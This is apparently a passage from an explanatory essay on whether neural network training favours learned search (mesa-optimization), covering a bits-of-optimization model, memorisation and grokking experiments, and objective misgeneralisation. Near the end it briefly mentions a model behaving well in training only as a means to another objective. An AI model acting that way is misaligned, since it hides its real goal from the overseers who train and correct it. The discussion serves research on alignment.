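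Most of what animals learn is also lost when their generation dies, and natural selection then only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits, as Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. This favors brains that can work things out afresh. Training puts less pressure on a network to do so, because the network keeps what it learns.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that one optimizer can produce another, but their argument does not depend on this comparison.

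### Why more capacity can reduce the need for search

Extra capacity can make search possible while also making it less necessary. Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose that a network will meet $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. $P$ is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. The total for each situation is

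$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The last term is not divided by $N$, because the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it meets. In this model, search therefore has the advantage when situations are varied.

Suppose that $f(x) = x^2$, with $P = 100$ and $N = 10$. The best choice is $x = 5$. Building the search uses 25 bits, and the other 75 provide 7.5 for each situation. Adding the 5 bits from search gives a total of 12.5 per situation, compared with 10 without search. If $P$ rises to 1,000, the best choice is still $x = 5$, but prepared responses now contribute 97.5 of the 102.5 bits, so search's share of the total falls from 40% to about 5%. If the number of situations then doubles to 20, the best $x$ doubles to 10.

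In this model, once there is enough training to build a search, greater variety in the tasks increases the pressure to search, but more training does not. The amount the network can compute when it runs limits $x$, and greater depth, more iterations or more written reasoning would raise that limit. The model probably overstates the need for search, because real situations have a lot in common, as positions in Hex do.

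Experiments on memorisation show a similar effect of size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division in a number system that wraps around like a clock. With seven numbers, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. The networks were trained on half the possible questions and tested on the rest. To measure memorisation separately, Song and Ye also trained networks on questions with random answers, which have no rule to discover.

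Larger networks were faster at both memorising random answers and learning division, but size sped up memorising much more. According to the fitted formulas, doubling a network's size roughly halves the time it takes to learn division. If the random answers would fill half of the network's storage before the doubling, the time to memorise them falls to about a sixteenth. Small networks therefore learned the rule for division without first memorising the examples, while larger ones often memorised the examples and learned the rule later.

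With enough different examples, networks of any size no longer showed this delay consistently. The formulas predicted that this would happen once the number system had about 168 numbers. Networks of some sizes still showed a consistent delay at 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The large networks that memorised first did eventually learn the rule, so the experiment shows a change only in what networks learn first. Applying a rule for division is also not search. Tests with different depths were inconclusive.

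*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports both effects in language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The larger models did better on new problems early in finetuning, but as it continued, the probability they gave to unseen correct text fell faster than in the smaller models.

A task that requires combining facts compares storage and reasoning more directly. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on networks of facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the rest. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. After long training, the middle-sized models had the lowest loss on the missing facts, although the largest models fitted the training facts best. Larger models could match that loss if training stopped early enough,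 but they did not improve on it.

The smallest model that could do the task well needed about 124 parameters for each bit of the fact network's complexity, or 0.008 bits per parameter. Models can memorise two bits per parameter, which is 250 times as many. The two figures measure different kinds of information, so the ratio can't be used to convert between reasoning and storage capacity. The team also changed width and depth together, so the results can't separate their effects on reasoning.

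### Why search might still win

The best reply to the argument from storage is that a network that searches can work out what to do in situations unlike any in its training, which memorised answers do not cover. Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Researchers have since found look-ahead inside Leela's network, which partly supports this prediction.

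Language models also see far more text than they can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) finds that models memorise until they have stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and that memorisation then declines as they begin to generalise. At that rate, Qwen 3 32B could store about 118 billion bits. It trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 300 per bit of storage. Qwen 3 0.6B had almost 17,000 tokens per bit, so it needed to compress its training text more.

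Training on new tasks and environments should add to this pressure, because it increases the variety that $N$ stands for. People who expect training to favor search also point out that an efficient search does not have to list every possible plan. It can split a problem into smaller ones, or rule out most options by ignoring some of the constraints at first. The same method can then serve many goals, which makes it a compact solution to a varied set of tasks.

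This is a good argument against memorisation, but a network that cannot memorise may still learn general rules of thumb. On the grids in Roy and Saparov's experiments, comparing coordinates solved new path problems without following any path. Such rules can also make better use of a forward pass. If a network divides a fixed amount of computation between ten candidate actions, each gets only a tenth. Training rewards accurate answers within that limit, so it will favour search only if comparing the candidates helps more than spending the same computation on a single judgement.

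Written reasoning may further reduce the pressure to develop a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building a search program into a system makes a learned optimizer less useful, because the system can already search. Similarly, a model that can compare plans in text may have less need to compare them internally. The model and its text together might still count as an optimizer, in which case written reasoning would mainly move the search into the text.

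### What the search would be for

We cannot infer from a network's capacity which objective it would optimize for, because training scores the network on its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a lamp that can be turned on only by a button, with a ten-second delay. A network optimizing for a lit lamp would behave the same as one optimizing for a pressed button, so training that rewards light cannot favor either one.

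The same thing could happen on the example graph if every training graph used the letter G for its goal. One network might search for whichever vertex the prompt names as the goal, and another might search for G. Both choose A when the prompt names G. If the prompt names Z instead, the first network chooses W and the second still chooses A. The two networks could have the same parameter count, depth and training compute.

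Hubinger and colleagues call large capacity "both a blessing and a curse", because it makes a crude approximation of the intended objective less likely but a learned optimizer more likely. Limits on running time discourage search, but if a network does search, they favour objectives that are easy to evaluate. For example, avoiding pain for its own sake, as people do, takes less computation than working out how a stubbed toe affects one's chances of having descendants. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that even a heavy penalty on running time would not rule out a model that behaves well in training only as a means to some other objective.

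Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will pursue a consistent objective, but they say this needs more study. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistency changes with model size. It divided a model's errors into bias, the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, the scatter between attempts. The errors of a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be mostly bias. Larger Qwen 3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy multiple-choice questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and possibly less so.

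In another experiment, the team trained transformers to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The transformers then had to continue from their own predictions. Bias and variance both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. The larger models were still better at reaching the lowest point, so this is not evidence that size makes networks worse optimizers. Each forward pass only had to predict the next step, which a transformer could do without comparing alternatives.
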